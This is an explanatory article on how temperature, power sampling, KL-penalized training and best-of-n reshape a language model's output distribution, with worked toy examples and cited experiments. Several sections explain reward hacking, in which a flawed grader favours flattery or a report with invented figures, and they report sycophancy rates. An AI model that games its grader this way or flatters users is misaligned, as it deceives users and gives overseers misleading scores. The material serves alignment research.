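# Sharpening and broadening a language model's output distribution: effects on aligned behavior

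## What it means to sharpen or broaden a model's outputs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot generates its reply by repeatedly drawing at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. The possible replies and their probabilities make up the model's output distribution. Sharpening this distribution concentrates probability on fewer replies, and broadening it spreads probability over more. Developers often do one or the other, either by changing a sampling setting, which takes effect immediately, or by training, which takes longer but changes the model itself.

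Sharpening and broadening both matter for aligned behavior, which means behavior that matches what developers and users intend. A model that usually answers honestly will still sometimes answer dishonestly, and sharpening can sometimes prevent this by making unusual responses rarer. But the unusual response can also be the good one, and training can concentrate probability on a response that merely scores well. These cases raise the question of whether the width of the distribution matters in itself, or whether it matters more which responses gain and lose probability.

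### From tokens to whole responses

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" to show how a model generates the next token. The network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. In a toy version with four candidates, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this process until it draws a special end-of-text token.

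Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole continuation. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the general rule is

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(end|x, y₁ … yₙ)

So a system that only computes next-token probabilities also determines the probability of every complete response, even though there are too many to list. The definition can also run in the other direction. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) starts from a distribution over complete strings and derives the next-token probabilities from it. Next-token probabilities do not always add up to a proper distribution over finite texts, a problem that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats at length. For instance, if the end-of-text token always had probability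 zero, every response would never end. Commercial services cap the length of a response, so this problem rarely matters in practice.

The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries things out and receives scores. It stands for a policy, which for a language model is the rule that gives each response y to a prompt x its probability. Changes are measured from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it was before the intervention. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that developers have typically already trained this model on examples of good replies. It is therefore fluent and follows instructions, and most of its responses are reasonable.

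### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the model has only four possible responses. Response A points out the plan's main flaw. B points out the same flaw in a more roundabout way. C flatters the user by praising the plan. D is a long report with invented figures, which the model rarely produces but which a flawed automatic grader would rate too highly. Only A and B are good responses. The middle column below shows the reference policy, and the columns on either side show the effect of temperature, T, the most common sampling setting.

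| Response | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (reference) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.685 | 0.50 | 0.379 |
| B (good) | 0.247 | 0.30 | 0.294 |
| C (flattery) | 0.062 | 0.15 | 0.208 |
| D (rare, overrated) | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.120 |
| Total for A and B | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.31 |

Temperature works by dividing every logit by T before the softmax. Since a probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, this comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one again:

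π_T(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/T) / Σ π(y′|x)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all responses y′. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the four probabilities become 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.365, and dividing by that total gives the left-hand column. At T = 2 the power is one half, and square roots take the place of squares. The ratios show what is going on. A starts out ten times as likely as D. Squaring makes it a hundred times as likely, and taking the root makes it only about three times as likely. The ranking never changes. As T approaches 0, all the probability goes to A, and the limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option. As T grows without bound, each response approaches 0.25.

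The example treats each response as a single choice, but real systems apply temperature to one token at a time. For long responses, the result differs from the power distribution, which reweights whole responses.

Jurafsky and Martin give the usual reasons for changing the temperature. Greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text. Plain sampling at T = 1 draws from a long tail of odd tokens, which are individually very unlikely but together come up often enough to produce weird sentences. A temperature somewhat below 1 is a compromise between the two.

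Developers often can no longer set the temperature of recent commercial models. Anthropic tells them to omit it from their requests in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and Google states in its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* that the interface ignores custom values. In the earlier *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google had advised against changing the temperature, warning that values below 1.0 could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. For such models, the width of the distribution depends on training and on any settings the provider controls internally.

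### Measuring spread and movement

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

The surprise at seeing response y is −log π(y|x), which is zero when the response is certain and large when it is rare. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. With four possible responses, entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always gives the same one, to log 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. The reference policy's entropy of 1.14 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 3.1 responses. That number falls to about 2.2 at T = 0.5 and rises to 3.7 at T = 2. For real responses, the entropy of the whole response equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies, so researchers can estimate it token by token.

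Entropy describes one distribution. To measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, so dropping a response adds little to it, while adopting one that the reference policy almost never gave adds a lot. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log(1/0.50), or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. One that always answers D has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats, though both policies have zero entropy. Many training methods subtract a multiple β of this divergence from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for such a KL penalty, which is that the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward.

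KL divergence does not measure harm. A model that always answers B diverges from the original distribution by 1.20 nats, but all its answers are good. Sampling at T = 2 raises the share of bad responses from a fifth to a third, with a divergence of only 0.06 nats.

Responses can be graded by a true reward or a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people want, such as a correct proof or useful advice. In the example, let it be 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, so that the average true reward equals the total for A and B in the table. Developers usually cannot compute the true reward for every response, so they optimize a proxy reward, a score meant to stand in for it. The proxy often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's preferences between responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem this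 way, with an imperfect reward model and an unobserved true reward. The flawed grader in the example is a reward model that gives D its highest score.

A proxy can be flawed without being dangerous. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it gives one point for cleaning the attic and none for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers the second outcome. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers.

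### Width, location and score

The word "sharper" conflates three properties of a policy. Width is how concentrated the probability is, regardless of which responses it is concentrated on. Location is which responses have the probability. Score is the quantity used to select those responses, such as the model's own likelihood or a reward model's output.

A distribution can keep the same width while its probability moves to different responses. Reversing the T = 0.5 column gives D probability 0.685, C 0.247, B 0.062 and A 0.007. The entropy is still 0.81 nats, because the formula uses only the four probabilities, not which responses they belong to. But the original column gives a good response 93% of the time and the reversed one 7% of the time. A graph of entropy during training would not distinguish these two policies.

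Lowering the temperature helped in the example only because the likely responses were the good ones. If the model instead tended to flatter, with probabilities of 0.50 for C, 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and still 0.05 for D, T = 0.5 would cut the share of good responses from 0.45 to 0.31, and T = 2 would raise it to 0.50. The operations and entropies are the same as in the table. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the probability that a model already places on high-quality responses coverage. The effect of sharpening by likelihood depends on both how much probability these responses have and how it is distributed among them.

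The score is easier to overlook, because different scores can produce the same behavior on a given prompt. A policy that always answers A might come from greedy decoding, or from training on a reward that favors accurate criticism. The two would be indistinguishable on this prompt, but if the most likely response to another prompt were flattering, greedy decoding would produce it and a policy trained on the reward would not. Huang and colleagues reserve the word "sharpening" for tilting a model toward responses that score highly on some measure of the model's own certainty. The broader usage covers any concentration of probability, so anyone using it has to state the score.

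Optimizing a score does not always make a policy narrower. Training on the flawed grader's scores could, for example, multiply D's weight by six, which after rescaling gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.24. Entropy rises from 1.14 to 1.31 nats, the same as at T = 2, so this counts as broadening if entropy is the only measure, even though the grader's favorite is now almost five times as likely as before. Entropy falls only if training keeps raising D's weight until D crowds out the other outputs.

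### Four outcomes

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same or falls. In the four-response example, it is the growth of D. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. Definitions differ on whether the true reward must fall. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the optimized policy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from, which would exclude a model that games its grader while its true reward stays the same.

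A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.50 on many factual questions and is right on half of them. Lowering the sampling temperature can raise that probability to 0.685, but the top answer stays the same and is still right only half the time.

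Refusal consistency means making the same decision, to refuse or to answer, each time the same prompt comes in. It depends only on the decision, while the width of the output distribution, measured by entropy, also depends on the wording. A model with a hundred equally likely ways of refusing a prompt and no chance of answering it has high entropy, yet it is perfectly consistent. Entropy can also be low when consistency is poor, as when a model has only one fixed refusal and one fixed answer and gives each half the time.

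Robustness across inputs means keeping the same aligned behavior when someone rewords the prompt, reformats it or takes it from a new domain. Low entropy doesn't guarantee this, because entropy describes the distribution of responses to one prompt at a time. Even a model with very low entropy can refuse a request every time in one wording and comply every time in another.

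## Sharpening by the model's own probabilities

A developer without a grader can still sharpen a model by using the model's own probabilities as the score. Huang and colleagues use the word "sharpening" only in this sense, and they call such a score a self-reward. Their main example is the log-likelihood of a response under the reference policy, log π_ref(y|x). A model perfectly sharpened by that score would always return the response that the reference policy makes most likely.

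Huang and colleagues argue that sharpening by the model's own probabilities helps with a computational problem, which is finding the responses the model scores highest. The method can seem circular because it adds no outside information, and the data-processing inequality rules out creating any by reprocessing what the model already contains. Scoring a finished response takes little computation, since one pass through the network gives the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are then added up. Finding the response with the highest score is much harder. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of only ten tokens, and finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every model. A model can therefore assign its highest probability to a good response that ordinary sampling almost never produces.

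Checking is easier than generating in this sense, but checking here means only computing a response's likelihood. The argument does not show that the most likely response is correct, which only experiments can establish.

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. They used seven models: four small Phi models from Microsoft, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six tasks covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8k), harder mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and college biology, physics and chemistry. The most probable response was right more often than a single random draw for every pairing of model and task. The improvement over greedy decoding was weaker. Every model improved on at least one task, and every task had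 at least one model that improved, but many pairings may have shown no gain. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

The researchers also trained the model on its own selected responses for four promising pairings of model and dataset. Compared with the original model's greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, 12% on ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8k, and by 9% for Mistral on MATH. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

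For some pairings of model and task, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was sometimes so weak at a task that its likelihoods were a poor guide to which responses were correct. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8k, the likeliest responses were short ones that skipped the working. Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a probability below one, so raw likelihood favors short responses. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens generally gave larger gains than using raw likelihood, as did choosing the most common final answer.

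Selection also depends on coverage, because it can only pick a response that appears among the samples. If the most likely response has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 draws will include it about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs a number of draws proportional to the inverse of that probability.

### One token at a time or the whole response

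Lowering the temperature takes less compute, but it sharpens the distribution over each next token rather than the distribution over whole responses. Suppose a model's first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely continuations follow "a" while only one follows "b". Each response that starts with "a" then has a probability of 0.06, and the one that starts with "b" has a probability of 0.4. Lowering the temperature makes "a" more likely, even though the most likely response starts with "b".

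| Method | Starts with "a" | Starts with "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Temperature, T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Greedy decoding (T → 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Power distribution, α → ∞ | 0 | 1 |

At T = 0.5, the program squares the two first-token probabilities, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the share of "a" rises to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of whole responses. The ten "a" responses get a weight of 0.0036 each, or 0.036 in total, and "b" gets 0.16. The share of "a" therefore falls to 0.036/0.196, or 0.18, and the gap between the two methods widens with more sharpening.

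Karan and Du (2025) prove the general version in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Both methods weight a candidate next token by the probabilities of all the responses that continue with it. Low temperature adds these probabilities and raises the sum to the power α = 1/T, whereas the power distribution raises each probability to the power α and then adds. Low temperature therefore favors tokens with many individually unlikely continuations more than the power distribution does. Karan and Du expect the power distribution to help with reasoning, where one plausible-looking step can leave a solution with no good way to continue.

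The two methods can also agree. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the likeliest response if that response has more than half the total probability. In the example, "b" has only 0.4, and greedy decoding misses it.

### A possible consequence for refusals

The difference might matter for safety, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. Refusals are often stock phrases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under greedy decoding, refused 91 harmful requests from one test set and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". Compliant answers vary much more, so each one has a small probability even when compliance as a whole is likely.

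Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers that all begin with "Sure". At T = 0.5 the refusal rate falls to about 1%. Under the power distribution with α = 2 it rises to about 93%. The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests, so the power distribution could make a model safer but also more likely to refuse those. Real refusals vary after their opening words, which would weaken the effect, and compliance that takes a fixed form, such as a one-word answer, could reverse it.

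There seems to be no direct test of this prediction, and the nearest evidence concerns empty responses. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a perfectly trained model that writes abstracts for a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts possible. If even one in a trillion training examples were instead one of ten bad outputs, the model's most likely response would be a bad output, although sampling would almost never produce it. They also used an exact search to find the most likely responses of real models. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, that response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's most likely response was a placeholder meaning "no output". In the fine-tuned models, the empty responses mostly occurred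 on open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers.

An empty response is not a refusal, and choosing the single most likely response corresponds to an infinite α, far above the values people use. Still, the refusal prediction relies on the same mechanism, in which a stock non-answer outranks every individual real answer because the real answers divide their probability among themselves.

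### Power sampling

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because its normalizing constant is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that position at low temperature. It then keeps the old or the new version, with probabilities chosen so that, after enough rewrites, the text should follow the power distribution. After ten attempts it moves on to the next block. On their mathematics problems, the procedure generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

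They set α to 4 and compared power sampling with plain sampling, sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
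|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
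| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all nine rows without any training. It also kept more variety than reinforcement learning. When Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of several responses was correct, power sampling scored well above the reinforcement-learned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But low temperature alone produced most of the improvement on mathematics (19 of the 25 points in the first row).

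*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) tested the same kind of sampler on five small open models and found a smaller margin over low temperature. The sampler beat low temperature by 2 to 5 points on MATH500 and made almost no difference on GPQA Diamond. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on HumanEval, its advantage was 2.7 points, compared with the 14.7 that Karan and Du reported.

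### Whether the power distribution deserves the credit

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers never get close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute, and that the gains come from searching for likely text. When Karan and Du's program rewrites a passage, the log-likelihoods of the old and new versions can differ by tens of nats. A difference of 20 nats makes one version nearly 500 million times as likely as the other, so the program almost always keeps the more likely version whether α is 2 or 4.

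If that is right, a plain search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this by comparing such a search with Power-SMC, a faster sampler that develops many partial responses in parallel. The search generated 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaced them with copies of the four most likely. On MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6%, the search 70.0% and low temperature alone 63.1%. On the two other models, the search came within a percentage point of Power-SMC. This is good evidence about Power-SMC, but the comparison did not include Karan and Du's own sampler. The critique of that sampler rests on diagnostics of how it accepts and rejects rewrites.

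*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate fault in that sampler's code. A rewrite could shorten a response but could not lengthen it again, so the program would miss its stated target even with unlimited time.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhou and colleagues. They noticed that rewriting from a random position mostly changes late details and seldom revisits an early choice, such as which proof technique to use. Their version rewrites from places where the next-token entropy jumps. It outperformed two forms of best-of-n in 11 of 12 comparisons across three tests and two models, at roughly equal token budgets, so better sampling does add something to selection among finished responses. However, it also produced more probable text than the original sampler, as a better search would.

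Both sides could be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Karan and Du claim that likelihood over whole responses can pick out better answers than token-by-token decoding, and later experiments on mathematics support this, though with smaller margins. The critique is about why accuracy improves. If any competent search for likely text gives the same accuracy, the exact shape of the power distribution contributes little to it. The shape could still matter for variety, since a search converges on a few top responses, while sampling with a moderate α still produces others.

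Talwar and colleagues also trained models to imitate the power distribution itself. This gave the best scores of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but made the base version collapse into very short answers, as expected given that raw likelihood favors short text. The samplers may work well partly because they don't sample exactly from the power distribution.

### When the likeliest response is a bad one

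All these methods need likely responses to be good ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, turn this premise into an exact condition for questions with right and wrong answers. Let P be the probability that a draw from the power distribution is correct. Then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) δ

where δ is the average log-likelihood of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the power distribution at the current α. More sharpening helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. For the flattering model described earlier, where the good responses had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 and flattery had 0.50, δ starts at about −0.53. The formula gives an initial loss of 0.13 in P per unit of α, close to the actual fall from 0.45 to 0.31 between α = 1 and α = 2.

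The sign of δ can change as α increases. Suppose a question has two correct responses with probabilities of 0.25 each, one common error with 0.30, and twenty rare errors with 0.01 each. Accuracy starts at 50% and rises to 58% at α = 2, because sharpening nearly eliminates the rare errors. It then falls to 49% at α = 4 and 24% at α = 10, because the common error is the most likely single response and its probability approaches 1 as α grows.

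Xiao and colleagues found that the best α also varied between problems in practice. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using five values of α. Accuracy was highest at 16 on one problem, reached 100% at 2 on another, and peaked in between on several others. With α fixed at 4, accuracy averaged 17 percentage points below the best setting for each problem. Choosing the best of five settings after seeing the results exaggerates that gap, but the results would be hard to explain if α had no effect on the sampler's output.

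Huang and colleagues found direct support for the premise. In every pairing of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones. But the comparison pools all the questions in a task, so easy questions could produce the pattern by themselves if models answer them both more confidently and more accurately. Sharpening only chooses among responses to the same question, so a pattern produced that way would not show that sharpening favors correct responses.

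*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's probability margin for its chosen option on GPQA Diamond was higher on correct responses across the whole test, but not among responses to the same question. The margin covers only the answer letter, so this result does not refute the premise that a model's more probable whole responses to a question are more likely to be correct. The gains from best-of-50 over random draws are better evidence for that premise than the test-wide difference, because best-of-50 selects among responses to the same question.

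The premise fails most plainly on common errors. Majority voting sharpens the distribution over final answers by drawing many responses and returning the most frequent answer. Bahuguna compared a vote over 64 responses with a single response on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy doesn't show these losses, because gains on the remaining questions outweighed them and raised it slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

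Taking more votes also does little to correct a model's misconception. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted policy effects, some of them counter-intuitive. Voting over ten runs raised accuracy on one group of counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Reasoning before answering can also make errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, on all five tests and for both models. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. In the same model, a higher log-probability for the answer, the signal that sharpening relies on, could predict correctness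 with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. The overall harm was small because reasoning also made the models wrong less often.

The evidence on flattery is less direct. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, gave in to pressure from a user. Under one form of pressure over several turns, 51.69% of answers were sycophantic. Under the same pressure, the written reasoning was sycophantic in 31% of cases for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and 79% for GPT-5.4-Mini. The experiment did not involve sharpening, and these rates are averages over many prompts. But for GPT-5.4-Mini to average 79%, sycophantic reasoning must have been the likelier outcome on more than half of the prompts. On those prompts, sharpening the choice between flattery and candor would make flattery more common. For Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, it would probably reduce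 flattery on more prompts than it increased it.

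## Sharpening toward a reward

Sharpening by likelihood favors responses that are already likely under the reference policy. A developer with a grader can instead favor responses that score well, even if the model rarely produces them. The developer can train the model to earn a high reward while a KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy, or use best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Both methods in effect multiply each response's reference probability by a weight that rises with its reward, and these weights determine which behaviors become more common.

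### The exponential tilt

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A small β makes it cheap to move away from the reference policy, so it means stronger optimization.

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into

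−β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the inner denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy π. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, where y is a whole sequence of steps. The distribution π* is usually called the exponential tilt of the reference policy.

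Suppose the flawed grader in the four-response example gives A and B, the two honest criticisms, a proxy reward of 1. It gives C, the flattering response, a 2 and D, the report with invented figures, a 4. With β = 1, the weighted probabilities are 0.50e, 0.30e, 0.15e² and 0.05e⁴, or 1.36, 0.82, 1.11 and 2.73. Dividing by their sum, 6.01, gives D a probability of 0.45, nine times what it had before. The average proxy reward rises from 1.30 to 2.55 while the average true reward falls from 0.80 to 0.36, which is reward exploitation. The penalty still keeps the policy from always answering D, which would earn a reward of 4 but incur a penalty of 3.00 nats, for a net score of 1.00 compared with the tilted policy's 1.79.

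Sharpening by likelihood is a special case of the same formula. If the reward is the log-likelihood log π_ref(y|x), the tilt becomes π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is the power distribution. At β = 1 the power is 2, which is equivalent to the T = 0.5 sharpening that cut D to 0.007 for the four responses. With the same β, D can therefore end up at 0.007 or 0.45, depending only on the reward.

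*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the tilt as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each response. A response with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so A and B stay at 5 to 3, whereas T = 0.5 changed their ratio to 25 to 9. An ideal optimizer therefore preserves variety among equally rewarded responses, but trained policies often lose it.

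*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can't sample from the tilt directly. The obstacle is the same kind of sum that prevents exact sampling from the power distribution, so reinforcement learning only approximates the tilt.

### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n needs no training, and its distribution is easier to derive. Let F(y) be a response's reward quantile, meaning the probability that a random draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y. Suppose first that rewards vary continuously, so that ties never happen. Any of the n draws could be the winner, and it wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability F(y)^(n−1). Hence

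π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × n F(y)^(n−1)

Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely. Best-of-4, for example, can at most quadruple a response's probability, and it makes responses in the bottom 63% by reward less likely. With best-of-16, only the top 17% become more likely.

The best-of-n formula uses only the reward's quantile, so a reward's rank matters but its size doesn't. If the grader gave D a 10 instead of a 4, the tilt with β = 1 would return D more than 99% of the time, while best-of-n would behave as before.

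When individual responses have sizable probabilities, the same response can appear more than once among the n draws, so the weight needs a correction. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula for distinct rewards. The probability that y wins is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y, which is F(y)^n, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. For D, this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, under best-of-4 and 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, under best-of-16. In the table, the tie between A and B is broken at random.

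| Response | Proxy reward | Reference | T = 0.5 | Tilt, β = 1 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.226 | 0.256 | 0.018 |
| B (good) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.011 |
| C (flattery) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.184 | 0.405 | 0.412 |
| D (rare, overrated) | 4 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.454 | 0.185 | 0.560 |
| Average proxy reward | | 1.30 | 1.08 | 2.55 | 1.96 | 3.09 |
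| Average true reward | | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.67 |

Best-of-16 gives a good response 3% of the time and T = 0.5 does so 93% of the time, although their entropies are the same to two decimal places. Most of the harm from the tilt and best-of-4 occurs while they make the distribution wider than it was originally.

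### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers often plot reward against KL divergence to compare methods, and for best-of-n they use a formula that depends only on n:

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is the average of the logarithm of the weight, log[n F^(n−1)], over the returned responses, where F is a response's reward quantile. This equals log n plus n − 1 times the average of log F. The returned response has the highest reward of n samples, so F behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly compared with the number of samples.

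*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact when every response has a different reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution. With finitely many possible responses, the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed after several papers had used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. Even a policy that always answers 1 has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives a larger value for every n from 5 upward. In the four-response example, the true divergences are 0.37 and 1.67 nats, compared with the formula's 0.64 and 1.84, and the divergence can never exceed 3.00 nats.

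The error is small when every response is individually unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.0005 nats. Long answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. With Google's Gemma 9B IT, and log-likelihood as the reward, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for the question "What is the capital of France?" Treating the bound as exact overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the original model and makes the method look less efficient than it is.

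### When the two methods agree

For continuous rewards, best-of-n weights each response by F^(n−1), where F is the response's reward quantile. This weight equals exp((n − 1) log F), so best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). It exactly matches the tilt toward the original reward only if that reward increases linearly with log F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove this for single-token responses in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*.

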